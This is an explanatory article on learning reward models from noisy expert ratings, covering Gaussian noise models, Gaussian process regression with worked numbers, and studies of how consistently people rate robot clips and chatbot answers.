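# Learning a Reward Model from Noisy Expert Ratings

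## What is being learned when an expert's ratings are noisy?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a machine's behaviour through trial and error. The machine, or agent, attempts a task, receives a number that measures how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Its rule for choosing what to do in a given situation is the policy, and the rule that turns behaviour into a number is the reward function. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected reward. If the reward function is badly chosen, even an algorithm that achieves this aim perfectly will produce a policy that is very good at the wrong thing.

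The reward for a board game is easy to state, say one point for a win, but the reward for picking up a box is harder. In 2014 Daniel, Viering and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning*, used robot grasping as their example of a task with no reliable measure of success. Roboticists had devised many formulas for the stability of a grasp, but these produced worse grasps than robots learned when a person moved the arm by hand. The group also wrote its own reward, which aimed for a certain total force across the fingertips. With it the robot learned to lift a small box filled with metal bars, but failed to keep the box in its original orientation, which the experimenters also wanted and which is hard to express in fingertip forces. They call this reward naive, so a determined engineer might well have done better.

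*Scalable Multi-Task Data Generation via Reinforcement Learning for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) still describes tuning rewards for robot hands as tedious work that engineers repeat for every task. It also shows how a sensible reward can go wrong. A reward might favour moving an object along a path recorded from a human, but if someone then shifts the target box, following the old path can drive the object into the box's side.

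A person could get around the problem by demonstrating the task, but the demonstrator has to be good at it, and some skills are awkward to demonstrate through a robot (Daniel and colleagues mention throwing a basketball). Judging an attempt is much easier, so the expert watches the robot and scores each attempt.

An expert cannot score every attempt, though, because a policy may need hundreds of them and the expert will lose patience before then. Researchers usually fit a reward model to the scores they have, which is a function that predicts the reward of behaviour nobody has scored. The model often needs only a short list of features, called the outcome and written o, rather than a full recording of the attempt. In the grasping experiment, the outcome was the set of force magnitudes at the fingertips. The policy then trains on the model's predictions, so any mistake in the reward model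 becomes a mistake in what the policy learns to do.

### A rating is a reward plus an error

Fitting such a function would be routine if the expert's scores were exact. They aren't, and the approach of Daniel and colleagues starts from a plain statement of what a score is:

rating = latent reward + error

The model for an expert's rating y is y = R(o) + η, with η ~ N(0, σ_n²). R(o) is the latent reward, the value the expert would assign to the behaviour if the rating had no error. It is latent because nobody, including the expert, observes it directly. The observation noise, η, is the part of the rating that would change if the expert scored the same behaviour again.

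The expression N(0, σ_n²) means that the error follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with mean zero and variance σ_n². The expert is therefore as likely to score too high as too low, and the errors average out over many ratings. About two thirds of ratings fall within one σ_n of the latent reward and about 95 per cent within two. For example, if the latent reward of a grasp is 60 on a scale of 0 to 100 and σ_n is 20, about two thirds of its ratings fall between 40 and 80. In the simplest form of the model, σ_n is also the same for every behaviour and the errors are independent of each other. These assumptions are made for convenience, and an expert's ratings can violate any of them.

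The model separates the expert's consistent judgement, which is the latent reward, from the variation between ratings. That judgement can differ from the real quality of the behaviour. If an expert consistently overrates fast grasps, the latent reward will too, and modelling the noise won't correct this because the preference for speed is present in every rating. Separating out the noise therefore doesn't establish whether the latent reward is worth optimising.

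### One grasp, rated 80 and then 40

Suppose an expert watches a grasp and rates it 80. A week later the expert sees a recording of the same grasp, does not recognise it, and rates it 40. The outcome o is identical both times.

A reward model R returns one number for each outcome. If an outcome o is rated 80 once and 40 another time, treating both labels as exact requires R(o) = 80 and R(o) = 40, which no function can satisfy. Discarding one rating restores consistency, but there is no good reason to prefer either.

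The noise model treats the two ratings, 80 and 40, as draws from a Gaussian centred on the same unknown value, so they can differ without conflicting. The task is to find the value that makes the pair most probable, which is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. At 60 the errors are +20 and −20, and their squares sum to 800. At 80 they are 0 and −40, which gives 1,600. The best estimate is the average, 60, provided the expert's other ratings have no bearing on this grasp. A latent reward of 80 is still quite possible. If σ_n is 20, the two ratings are about 0.37 times as probable under a latent reward of 80 as under 60. Under a latent reward of 100, they are less than 0.02 times as probable as under 60.

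Ordinary least-squares curve fitting also returns 60, because minimising squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian noise. Modelling the noise explicitly adds σ_n, which gives a measure of how far to trust the 60. It also lets us check the assumed noise level against the ratings. If this expert's σ_n were only 5, two ratings of the same grasp should differ by 40 points or more less than once in ten million pairs, so a gap that large means that either the noise is larger or something besides noise is affecting the ratings.

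An expert's ratings may well differ because the expert's standards have changed. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, studied people who train an agent by signalling approval and disapproval while it acts. They conjectured, but had not tested, that a trainer's standards rise as the agent improves. If the expert in the example has grown stricter over the week, the 40 is the current opinion, and averaging it with the 80 is a mistake. The basic model holds the latent reward fixed, so it treats this change as error.

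Experts rarely rate the same behaviour twice, so contradictions in their ratings usually stay hidden. More often, two grasps with almost the same fingertip forces are rated 80 and 40. A model that treats labels as exact can fit this pair only by making the reward change sharply between nearly identical outcomes. Training then pushes the policy toward the higher-rated grasp, even though the gap may reflect only a lapse in the expert's attention. A noise model can put both grasps near 60 and attribute the gap to error. A behaviour's only rating also contains error, which is no smaller because there is no second rating to reveal it.

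### Observation noise and model uncertainty

In the example, both the grasp's latent reward and the expert's next rating of it are uncertain. Collecting more ratings gradually reduces the uncertainty about the latent reward but leaves most of the uncertainty about the next rating. If an expert's scores scatter by 20 points, they will still do so however well we know their average.

Statisticians call the scatter aleatoric uncertainty and the doubt about the underlying quantity epistemic uncertainty. For ratings the plainer names are observation noise and model uncertainty. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, show how the two combine: the total variance of a prediction is the average noise variance plus the variance that comes from not knowing the right model. Applied to ratings, that is

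variance of the next rating = σ_n² + σ²(o)

where σ²(o) stands for the remaining uncertainty about the latent reward at outcome o. If σ_n is 20 and the ratings of this one grasp are the only information, σ²(o) is 400 divided by the number of ratings. The columns below give standard deviations, the square roots of these variances, in rating points.

| Ratings of the same grasp | Observation noise | Uncertainty about the latent reward | Expected spread of the next rating |
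|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.0 | 28.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 14.1 | 24.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 20 | 4.0 | 20.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 2.0 | 20.1 |

After a hundred ratings, the latent reward is known to within a few points, but the next rating is still about as hard to predict as it would be if the latent reward were known exactly. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty in classifiers, notes that smaller noise also lowers model uncertainty indirectly. If σ_n were 10 instead of 20, two ratings instead of eight would be enough to estimate the latent reward to within about 7 points.

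The boundary between the two also depends on which features the model receives. Suppose two grasps have identical fingertip forces, but one leaves the box level and the other tips it over, so the expert rates them 80 and 40. If the outcome contains only forces, the reward model receives the same input for both grasps and treats the difference in ratings as noise. If the outcome also included the box's orientation, the model could learn that difference as part of the reward. Haußmann and colleagues illustrate the general point with a die roll, which is random only for someone who does not track the die's motion. Noise from missing features would not show up if the expert rated one grasp repeatedly, so a fitted σ_n can be larger than the expert's own inconsistency. However, added features typically raise model uncertainty, especially when they are of little use, according to *JUCAL*.

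More ratings remove model uncertainty only if the model is roughly right. If an expert always scores ten points too high, the zero-mean assumption is false. As ratings accumulate, their average then converges to a value ten points too high while the estimated uncertainty shrinks.

### Where the explicit noise model came from

Learning from human signals predates this formulation. Knox and Stone's 2009 system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), fitted a model to a human trainer's signals and chose the action with the highest predicted approval. When the trainer gave a signal, the algorithm compared it with the prediction and corrected the model. When the trainer gave none, it made no correction, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention. Small corrections average out some of the trainer's error. However, TAMER never asked for feedback, and the linear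 model in Knox and Stone's experiments did not estimate its own uncertainty. Without such an estimate, a system has little basis for deciding when a question is worth the trainer's time.

In 2014, Daniel and colleagues included the expert's error in their model. They wrote that "the expert can only give noisy samples of his implicit reward function" and set up the regression problem above, with zero-mean Gaussian noise. They solved it with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives both a predicted reward and an uncertainty for each outcome. In the 2015 journal version, *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues gave the rating and the latent reward separate symbols and described the noise variance as a model of the human's imprecision. Earlier work had dealt with noisy rankings and imperfect demonstrations, so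 they claimed novelty only for using numerical ratings, with an explicit noise model, on real robots whose states and actions vary continuously. *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) extended the idea to dialogue systems, adding a noise term for users' judgments of whether a conversation with a machine had succeeded.

### The same problem in language models

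The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make language models helpful and safe. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, presents human preference data as a substitute. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model on answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model that gives the preferred answers higher scores. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers with high predicted reward, while a penalty keeps it close to its starting point. The latent reward is hidden, as it is in the grasping task, and the feedback is noisy. The feedback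 also comes from many people, who may want different things.

Most of these reward models return a single number for each answer, and *RewardUQ* (2026) criticises them for overlooking the model uncertainty that comes from limited feedback. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey, distinguishes reward models that predict a distribution of scores, whose variance reflects ambiguity in the human data, from Bayesian ones that represent uncertainty about the model's own parameters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) still uses the bell curve, giving each answer a mean reward and its own Gaussian spread.

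## How noisy are expert ratings, and why ask for numbers at all?

The noise model requires a number from the expert, but developers of language models usually ask annotators which of two answers is better. Robotics researchers used a similar method, in which the expert judges whether a new attempt beats the best one so far. Daniel and colleagues accepted that people are better at comparing than at scoring, but objected that each comparison conveys at most one bit, the information in a choice between two equally likely options. If the expert prefers grasp A to grasp B, the preference doesn't show whether A was only slightly neater or B failed to hold the box.

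*Learning a Reward Model from Noisy Expert Ratings* uses old psychology experiments to estimate how much information a numerical rating can convey. It cites George Miller's 1956 review for a channel capacity of 1.6 to 3.9 bits when people judge stimuli that vary in one respect, such as the pitch of a tone. This means people can reliably tell apart about 3 to 15 levels. The capacity rises when the stimuli vary in more than one respect. The paper also cites Hake and Garner (1951), who compared judgements in prescribed categories with judgements on a scale. People did somewhat better with the scale, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer a fine scale to a handful of categories.

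The two sides of this argument are not quite comparable. One bit is what a comparison conveys if the expert never errs, while Miller's figures come from fallible people judging very simple things. A rating of a grasp could convey much less. If both the latent rewards and the noise are Gaussian, information theory gives

information in one rating = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ_n²) bits

where s is the standard deviation of the latent rewards across the behaviours the expert sees. Rewards that cover a scale of 0 to 100 evenly have an s of about 29. A rating then conveys roughly 2.6 bits if σ_n is 5, 1.6 bits if it is 10 and 0.8 bits if it is 20. At the last of these, the expert would do better to make error-free comparisons. The case for numbers therefore depends on how noisy real ratings are.

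### Early evidence from human teachers

Daniel and colleagues cite Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) and Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) for their claim that people's ratings of actions are considerably noisy, but give no figure. The amount of noise is awkward to judge because human rewards may not work like those in standard reinforcement learning. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had untrained people teach a simulated robot by controlling its reward signal, to test the usual assumption that they do. According to *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), another 2006 paper by Thomaz and Breazeal found that people's reward signals correspond to future rewards as well as past actions.

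A reward meant to encourage what the robot is about to do doesn't measure what the robot has just done, even noisily, so averaging more of these rewards wouldn't recover a score for the past behavior. Daniel and colleagues avoid much of this problem by showing the expert a complete attempt and asking them to rate it.

In most of the simulations, a program replaced the expert. It computed the reward for a simulated arm reaching for a target, then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 20. For comparison, a human expert rated attempts at the same task by marking a vertical bar on a screen, and the robot learned about equally well. That supports using the program as a stand-in, but it doesn't measure the human's noise, because learning may go equally well at several noise levels. The simulated noise was only 2 per cent of the maximum reward of 1,000, and people who rate the same thing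 twice tend to differ by a good deal more than that.

### One person rates the same thing twice

Yu and colleagues measured rating noise directly. They recorded a robot arm trying to press a button and cut the recording into 100 three-second clips, each showing one movement. Ninety crowdworkers rated all the clips, then rated the same 100 again without being told they were repeats. Half clicked "good" or "bad" and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. Three robotics experts had tried the task beforehand, and none noticed the repetition.

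The table gives the average share of clips on which workers agreed with their earlier answer. For comparison, the last column gives the share expected from someone who clicks at random, with every option equally likely.

| Answer | Agreement with own earlier answer | Agreement from random clicking |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10, same number | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10, within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
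| 0 to 10, within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The numbers look far less reliable than the two buttons when only exact matches count as agreement. But eleven options offer many more ways to disagree, and most of the disagreements were small. Yu and colleagues found no significant difference between the numbers and the buttons when they counted ratings within two points of each other as agreement. That allowance is generous because it can cover five of the eleven options, but agreement was still well above what random clicking would produce.

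If the errors were Gaussian, the three agreement rates for numbers would give rough estimates of σ_n of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.5 points, or 11 to 15 points on a scale of 0 to 100. By the formula above, a score would then convey between 1.1 and 1.5 bits if the clips' latent rewards covered the scale evenly. The three estimates should match, but they rise with the tolerance because large disagreements were more common than a single Gaussian predicts, perhaps because some workers were much more careless than others.

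Some of the disagreement came from workers' standards drifting between sessions. For 41 of the 45 workers who gave numbers, the average rating changed by more than half a point from the first session to the second, more often rising than falling. The change was statistically significant for 27 of the workers who gave numbers, compared with 15 of the 45 who used the buttons. Knox and Stone had linked such shifts to an agent's improvement, but this robot did not improve. Drift also moves many ratings in the same direction, so the errors are not independent.

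### Repeated ratings of language-model answers

The data used for RLHF rarely includes repeat ratings by the same person. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of these pairs, about one in five. One annotator saw the same exchange three times, in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a friendly offer of help, and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

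That annotator's case is one of 44 in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average, but the researchers had selected cases with a gap of at least 15, so the average doesn't describe ordinary ratings. The cases still give some idea of where the error comes from. After reading them, Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 to what survey researchers call non-attitudes, answers from people who have no opinion but have to say something. People are unlikely to have a stable preference about a greeting, for example.

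In another 14 cases, the annotator seemed to apply different standards on different days. One person gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because the answer seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like misreading, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question. These are the researchers' interpretations, and they acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable opinion can produce the same scores.

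If they are right, the idea of a latent reward is less well founded for some items than for others. The annotator may have had no value in mind for the greeting, and a reward model can fit the average of 10, 50 and 100 without that average meaning very much. The idea makes more sense for a grasp that drops the box, because the expert has a reason to score it low. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves think that many judgements between clearly better and worse answers rest on stable preferences.

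They also looked at PluriHarms, a dataset in which annotators rate from 0 to 100 how harmful a request to a chatbot would be. Nobody rated an identical request twice, but some requests differed only in wording. Two asked how to find weaknesses in a commercial app by taking its code apart. One mentioned a security researcher and the other a course of study. Their average ratings were 48 and 49. Of the 90 people who rated both, 63 per cent gave scores within 15 points of each other, but 22 per cent gave scores more than 30 points apart. A bell curve fitted to the 63 per cent figure would put only about 7 per cent of people more than 30 points apart. As with the robot clips, most people were fairly consistent and a minority were very inconsistent, which a single σ_n describes badly.

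Some ratings are much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of chatbot answers on a five-point scale, then rated some of them again after a substantial delay with the two answers in the opposite order. Their ratings changed by 0.33, 0.25 and 0.21 points on average for the three qualities they judged. Since ratings on this scale can only change by whole points, at least two thirds of them stayed the same. A five-point scale misses small changes of opinion that a 100-point scale would record, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others.

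### Differences between people, and coarse scales

Ratings in a typical dataset vary both because each person is inconsistent and because different people use the same scale differently. In the button-pressing experiment, a worker's pattern of numerical scores differed significantly from those of 84 per cent of the other workers on average, compared with 58 per cent when there were only two buttons. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) describes some of the 1,394 PRISM annotators as compressing the 0–100 scale, some as stretching it and some as starting from a different baseline. These habits are fairly stable, so a developer who knows who gave each rating can partly correct for them. A reward model fitted to pooled ratings without names will treat these differences as noise, though the problem doesn't arise for a robot with one expert.

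Coarse scales add a rounding error. Suppose an expert divides a range of 0 to 100 into equal classes and reports only the class. If the latent rewards cover the range evenly, the rounding error has a standard deviation of about 14 points with two classes, 7 with four and 2.4 with twelve. Using more than twelve classes gains little if the expert's own inconsistency is 11 to 15 points.

Rounding error, unlike inconsistency, can be the same every time an expert rates a grasp. A perfectly consistent expert who can only answer "good" or "bad" will call a grasp good every time whether its latent reward is 55 or 95, so repeated ratings can't distinguish the two. A somewhat inconsistent expert would call a grasp with a reward of 55 bad fairly often and one with a reward of 95 bad hardly ever, so averaging many answers could separate them. High agreement between repeated ratings is therefore weak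 evidence that the scale is informative.

All of these sources of spread were probably present in a human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026). Eight participants watched clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a simulated one-legged robot hopping, or both. They chose how many rating classes to use, could add a class if they saw something worse than their current minimum, and could skip a clip if they were unsure. They ended up with 4 to 12 classes, which could convey at most 2 to 3.6 bits. This is within the range from Miller's review, but the ratings would have conveyed less than the maximum because some participants put only one clip in certain classes.

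Participants frequently gave different ratings to clips with similar returns (the total reward under the simulator's own formula). These differences aren't necessarily noise, because the participants weren't rating the return. For the arm, they were instructed to favour slow, controlled movement and time spent near the target, and two clips can differ in those respects while earning about the same total. Kharyal and colleagues suggest that the ratings captured preferences that the formula misses. The study did not compare a participant's ratings of the same clip, so we can't tell how much of the variation was preference and how much was error.

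The spread in the ratings, whatever its source, had little effect on the trained policies. The researchers trained reward models on 100 ratings from each participant and then trained policies on those models. In the reaching task, policies trained using simulated, error-free ratings did only slightly better than those trained using participants' ratings. The test also favoured the simulated ratings, because the researchers had computed them from the same return they used to score the policies.

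Part of the explanation is that their method, R4, uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each class and trains the reward model to rank them as the participant did, so an error that leaves the order intact doesn't affect training. Their analysis of noisy labels shows that the method can still learn the right order if better behaviour receives a higher rating on average. The result is encouraging, but it comes from eight participants and two simple simulated tasks, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work with harder judgements.

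### The practical case for each

The one-bit argument omits an advantage of comparisons, which is that they don't depend on how each annotator uses the rating scale. An annotator who adds ten points to every score, or keeps every score between 60 and 80, will still prefer the same answer when shown two side by side. Drifting standards matter less for the same reason. A developer who pools answers from hundreds of strangers therefore has good reason to ask for comparisons, even if each one conveys less information than a rating.

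Comparisons are also noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to repeat 75 comparisons between chatbot answers written for them. They preferred the same answer as before 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The researchers considered the slight preferences too unreliable and left them out when they trained and tested their reward model.

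If each choice had the same independent chance of being wrong, and every change were a reversal, 68 per cent agreement would mean one choice in five was wrong. A comparison with that error rate conveys about 0.3 bits, well below the estimate for scores of robot clips. But the people, tasks and delays were all different, and judging a chatbot's personal answer is probably harder than judging whether an arm moved toward a button.

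Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested ratings and comparisons on the same simulated tasks. Reward models trained on either became less accurate as the researchers added noise, and comparisons were not generally better. However, the researchers used similar noise levels for both, so the experiment could not test the main argument for comparisons, which is that people make them more reliably. They call for human studies to find realistic noise levels for each kind of feedback.

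Comparisons save annotators less effort than one might expect. Yu and colleagues' workers took about as long to choose a number as to choose between two buttons, roughly half an hour for 200 clips. Kharyal and colleagues' participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, but they made no comparisons to serve as a baseline. Annotators must also watch both clips when comparing two new ones, so 100 comparisons can mean watching 200 clips.

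The extra information in a numeric rating is useful only if the learning method can extract it. When Yu and colleagues trained robots on the raw 0–10 scores, subtracting five so that low scores counted as negative, the robots did slightly worse on average than those trained on "good" and "bad" labels. The scores led to better performance than the labels only after the researchers filtered and rescaled them.

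In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Biyik and colleagues (2022) tried a compromise between ratings and plain choices. The user sees two robot movements and sets a slider to show how strongly they prefer one. This records the strength of preference, which a plain choice discards, and still lets the user compare the movements directly. But the user is again giving a number, and two users with the same preference may set the slider differently.

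## How does regression with Gaussian noise recover the reward?

An expert's rating of one grasp also gives information about similar grasps, so a reward model can learn more from noisy ratings by combining them than by treating each one separately. Daniel and colleagues combined them with Gaussian process regression, in which a pair of equations determines how far each rating moves the estimated reward of the grasp it describes and of other grasps.

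To illustrate the equations with numbers, suppose the expert rates grasps on a scale where 0 is mediocre. The expert gives grasp A a rating of 80 and has not rated grasp B, which is fairly similar to A.

### Assumptions made before the first rating

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's standard textbook, defines a Gaussian process as a collection of random variables in which every finite subset has a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the variables are the latent rewards R(o), one for each possible outcome o. A mean for each outcome and a covariance for each pair of outcomes fully specify the process.

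Daniel and colleagues set the mean to zero everywhere, which suited their expert's rating scale of −1000 to 1000. On a scale of 0 to 100, a zero mean would imply that every unrated grasp is terrible, so subtracting 50 from the ratings first would be sensible.

For the covariance they chose the squared exponential kernel:

k(o, o′) = σ_f² exp(−|o − o′|² / 2ℓ²)

The signal variance, σ_f², describes how widely latent rewards vary around the mean. In the example it is 10,000, so before any rating the reward of each grasp has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The length scale, ℓ, determines how quickly the correlation between the rewards of two outcomes falls as the distance between the outcomes, |o − o′|, grows. The correlation is 0.88 at half a length scale, 0.61 at one, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. The rewards of grasps A and B have a correlation of 0.6, so the grasps are about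 one length scale apart.

This kernel assumes a very smooth reward, which isn't always realistic. A box may stay in the hand at one grip force and slip out at a slightly lower one, and the expert's opinion of the grasp will drop suddenly too. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) notes that smoother kernels can give smaller posterior standard deviations, but are more likely to be wrong when the true function is rough. Near the force where the box slips, the model would smooth out the drop and could be overconfident about it.

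### One rating of 80

The expert's rating of A is y = R(A) + η, where the noise η has variance σ_n² = 400. Since the noise is independent of the reward, the rating has variance 10,000 + 400 = 10,400 and covariance 10,000 with R(A).

Suppose we estimate R(A) by multiplying the rating by some weight w. The expected squared error of that estimate is

10,000 − 2w × 10,000 + w² × 10,400

which is smallest when w = 10,000/10,400, or about 0.96. The estimate is therefore 0.96 × 80 = 76.9. The expected squared error that remains is 10,000 − 10,000²/10,400 = 385, whose square root is 19.6. With jointly Gaussian variables, no more complicated rule can improve on this one, and the remaining error is also Gaussian. The latent reward of A thus has a posterior mean of 76.9 and a posterior standard deviation of 19.6.

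The estimate is a little below 80 because a high rating is partly evidence of a good grasp and partly evidence that the expert rated too high. This shrinkage toward the prior mean is slight here because the latent rewards vary much more than the errors do.

The calculation for B is the same except for the covariance between the rating and R(B), which is 0.6 × 10,000 = 6,000. The weight falls to 6,000/10,400, or 0.58, and the posterior mean is 46.2. The posterior variance is 10,000 − 6,000²/10,400 = 6,538, so the standard deviation is 80.9. The rating raises the estimate for B considerably, but B could still easily be a bad grasp.

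*Gaussian Processes*, a chapter of Garnett's textbook on Bayesian optimisation, shows that one observation multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the observation and the quantity of interest. The rating of A has a correlation of 0.98 with R(A) and 0.59 with R(B). The rule doesn't include the rating's value, so the uncertainty about each grasp would have been the same if the rating had been 10 or 300.

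### Several ratings at once

With n ratings, the single weight becomes a list of n weights, and these must allow for the overlap between ratings of similar grasps. Let K be the n × n table of kernel values between every pair of rated outcomes, k the list of kernel values between the rated outcomes and a new outcome o, and **y** the list of ratings. Then

μ(o) = kᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ **y**

σ²(o) = k(o, o) − kᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k

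where I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first equation gives the posterior mean, a weighted sum of the ratings. The second subtracts from the prior variance whatever the ratings have explained.

The matrix K + σ_n² I contains the covariances between the ratings. The noise variance σ_n² appears only on the diagonal because each rating has its own independent error, even when the expert rates the same grasp twice.

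Suppose the expert rates A again and gives it 40. The matrix is now

| | First rating of A | Second rating of A |
|---|---|---|
| First rating of A | 10,400 | 10,000 |
| Second rating of A | 10,000 | 10,400 |

Solving the equations gives each rating a weight of 0.49, so the posterior mean of A is 0.49 × (80 + 40) = 58.8. This is slightly below the plain average of 60 because the prior pulls the estimate down. The standard deviation falls to 14.0.

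| Ratings of A so far | Grasp A, mean and standard deviation | Grasp B, mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 100 | 0 and 100 |
| 80 | 76.9 and 19.6 | 46.2 and 80.9 |
| 80 and 40 | 58.8 and 14.0 | 35.3 and 80.4 |

The second rating lowers the estimate for B by 11 points but hardly reduces its uncertainty. Even if we knew the reward of A exactly, the reward of B would still have a standard deviation of 80 because the two grasps are different, so an expert who wants to teach the robot about B should rate B directly.

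The model becomes more certain about A even though its two ratings, 80 and 40, are far apart. Two ratings of 60 would have produced the same standard deviation, 14.0. *Regression* points out that the posterior variance in the Gaussian model always depends on which outcomes the expert rated, not on the ratings they gave. Disagreement between ratings increases the uncertainty only if it leads us to raise the noise variance, which the example holds fixed at 400.

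The 2015 paper by Daniel and colleagues adds the noise variance σ_n² to the posterior variance, which gives the variance of the expert's next rating instead of the variance of the latent reward. After the first rating of A, the variance would be 785 instead of 385, and the standard deviation would be 28.0 instead of 19.6. The 2014 paper leaves out σ_n², so the same symbol has different meanings in the two versions.

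### What happens if the noise is zero

If we treat the ratings as exact, σ_n² is zero and all four entries of the matrix above become 10,000. The determinant is then 10,000 × 10,000 − 10,000 × 10,000 = 0. The matrix is therefore singular (it has no inverse), and the equations for the posterior have no solution. This is the algebraic form of the contradiction described earlier.

*An analytic comparison of regularization methods for Gaussian Processes* (Mohammadi, Le Riche and colleagues, 2016) examines two ways around the problem. One is to add a positive constant to the diagonal of the matrix, which is mathematically the same as assuming observation noise. This raises every eigenvalue by that constant. In the example, the eigenvalues go from 20,000 and 0 to 20,400 and 400, so none is zero and the matrix can be inverted.

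The other option is the pseudoinverse, which exists even for singular matrices. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that using it averages the outputs at a repeated point and sets the variance there to zero. Grasp A would get a reward of exactly 60 with no uncertainty, even though the expert's ratings of 80 and 40 should leave some. Adding a constant to the diagonal is therefore clearly the better choice for noisy ratings.

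Near repeats are a more common problem. Mohammadi and colleagues note that methods that search for an optimum tend to cluster points around it, and a policy that is settling on one way of grasping will do the same. With near repeats and no noise, the matrix still has an inverse, but the predictions can be absurd.

Suppose the expert rates two grasps 80 and 40, and the correlation between their rewards is 0.99. For simplicity, let the outcome be a single feature, such as total grip force, and let the grasp rated 80 be the firmer one. A third grasp is firmer still, by one length scale. The table gives the predictions with and without noise.

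| Noise variance | Grasp rated 40 | Grasp rated 80 | Firmer, unrated grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 80 | 205 ± 56 |
| 400 | 55 | 63 | 68 ± 78 |

Without a noise term, the model extends the steep rise between the two rated grasps and predicts 205 for an unrated grasp. The model with a noise term predicts 68 for the same grasp, with more uncertainty. A policy trained on the first model would squeeze much harder.

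### The link to least squares

If there is no prior, the Gaussian noise model gives the same fit as ordinary least squares, as in the earlier example where both returned the average of 80 and 40. The logarithm of the probability of the ratings is

−Σ (yᵢ − R(oᵢ))² / 2σ_n² − n log σ_n + constant

where the sum runs over the n ratings. If σ_n is the same for every rating, it scales all the squared differences equally, so it cannot change which function has the smallest sum. Someone fitting a straight line to ratings as a function of grip force would get the same line whether they assumed a σ_n of 5 or 50. They would only disagree about how far to trust it.

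The size of the noise affects the fit once there is a prior to weigh against the ratings. The posterior mean is the function that minimises

Σ (yᵢ − R(oᵢ))² + σ_n² ‖R‖²

where ‖R‖², the squared norm of R, is a penalty that grows as the function becomes larger or less smooth than the kernel leads us to expect. Statisticians call this kernel ridge regression. *Regression* derives the simpler version for linear models, where the penalty falls on the model's weights.

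For the single rating of A, the expression reduces to (80 − r)² + 0.04r², where r is the estimated reward and 0.04 is 400/10,000. An estimate of 80 fits the rating exactly, but the penalty brings its total to 256. An estimate of 76.9 misses the rating by 3.1 points but has a total of 246, the lowest possible.

The posterior mean depends on the noise and signal variances only through their ratio. If both variances were four times as large, the estimate would still be 76.9, but its standard deviation would double to 39.2. In Daniel and colleagues' system, the policy learner receives only the mean, so the ratio is enough for training the policy. To decide whether to ask the expert again, the system also uses the standard deviation, which depends on the actual sizes of the variances.

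Many people choose the penalty in ridge regression by trying several strengths and keeping the one that predicts best on held-out data. They can get exactly the same reward predictions as someone who models the expert's error. The noise model ties the penalty to the size of that error and shows how the penalty should change with the amount of data. Software often minimises the average squared difference instead of the sum, and *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* shows that the equivalent penalty is then σ_n²/n. A developer who tunes this penalty on 50 ratings and leaves it unchanged for 5,000 will shrink the estimates far too much.

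### Ratings of totals and differences

So far each rating has described one outcome. An expert may find it easier to give one score to a whole attempt, even if the reward model assigns a separate reward to each moment of it. The expert may also prefer to say how much better one attempt was than another. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on learning good policies from few questions, cover both cases with what they call a linear reward query. The expert's answer is

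y = c₁R(o₁) + c₂R(o₂) + … + error

with Gaussian error of variance σ_n² and known coefficients c. A single rating has one coefficient of 1, a total has all its coefficients equal to 1, and a difference has one coefficient of 1 and one of −1.

Lindner and colleagues prove that if the reward is a Gaussian process before we observe such an answer, it is still one afterwards. This is because a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, and adding independent Gaussian noise doesn't change that. The answer and all the latent rewards are therefore jointly Gaussian, which is all the earlier derivation needed. To apply it, we only need the answer's variance and its covariance with the reward of interest.

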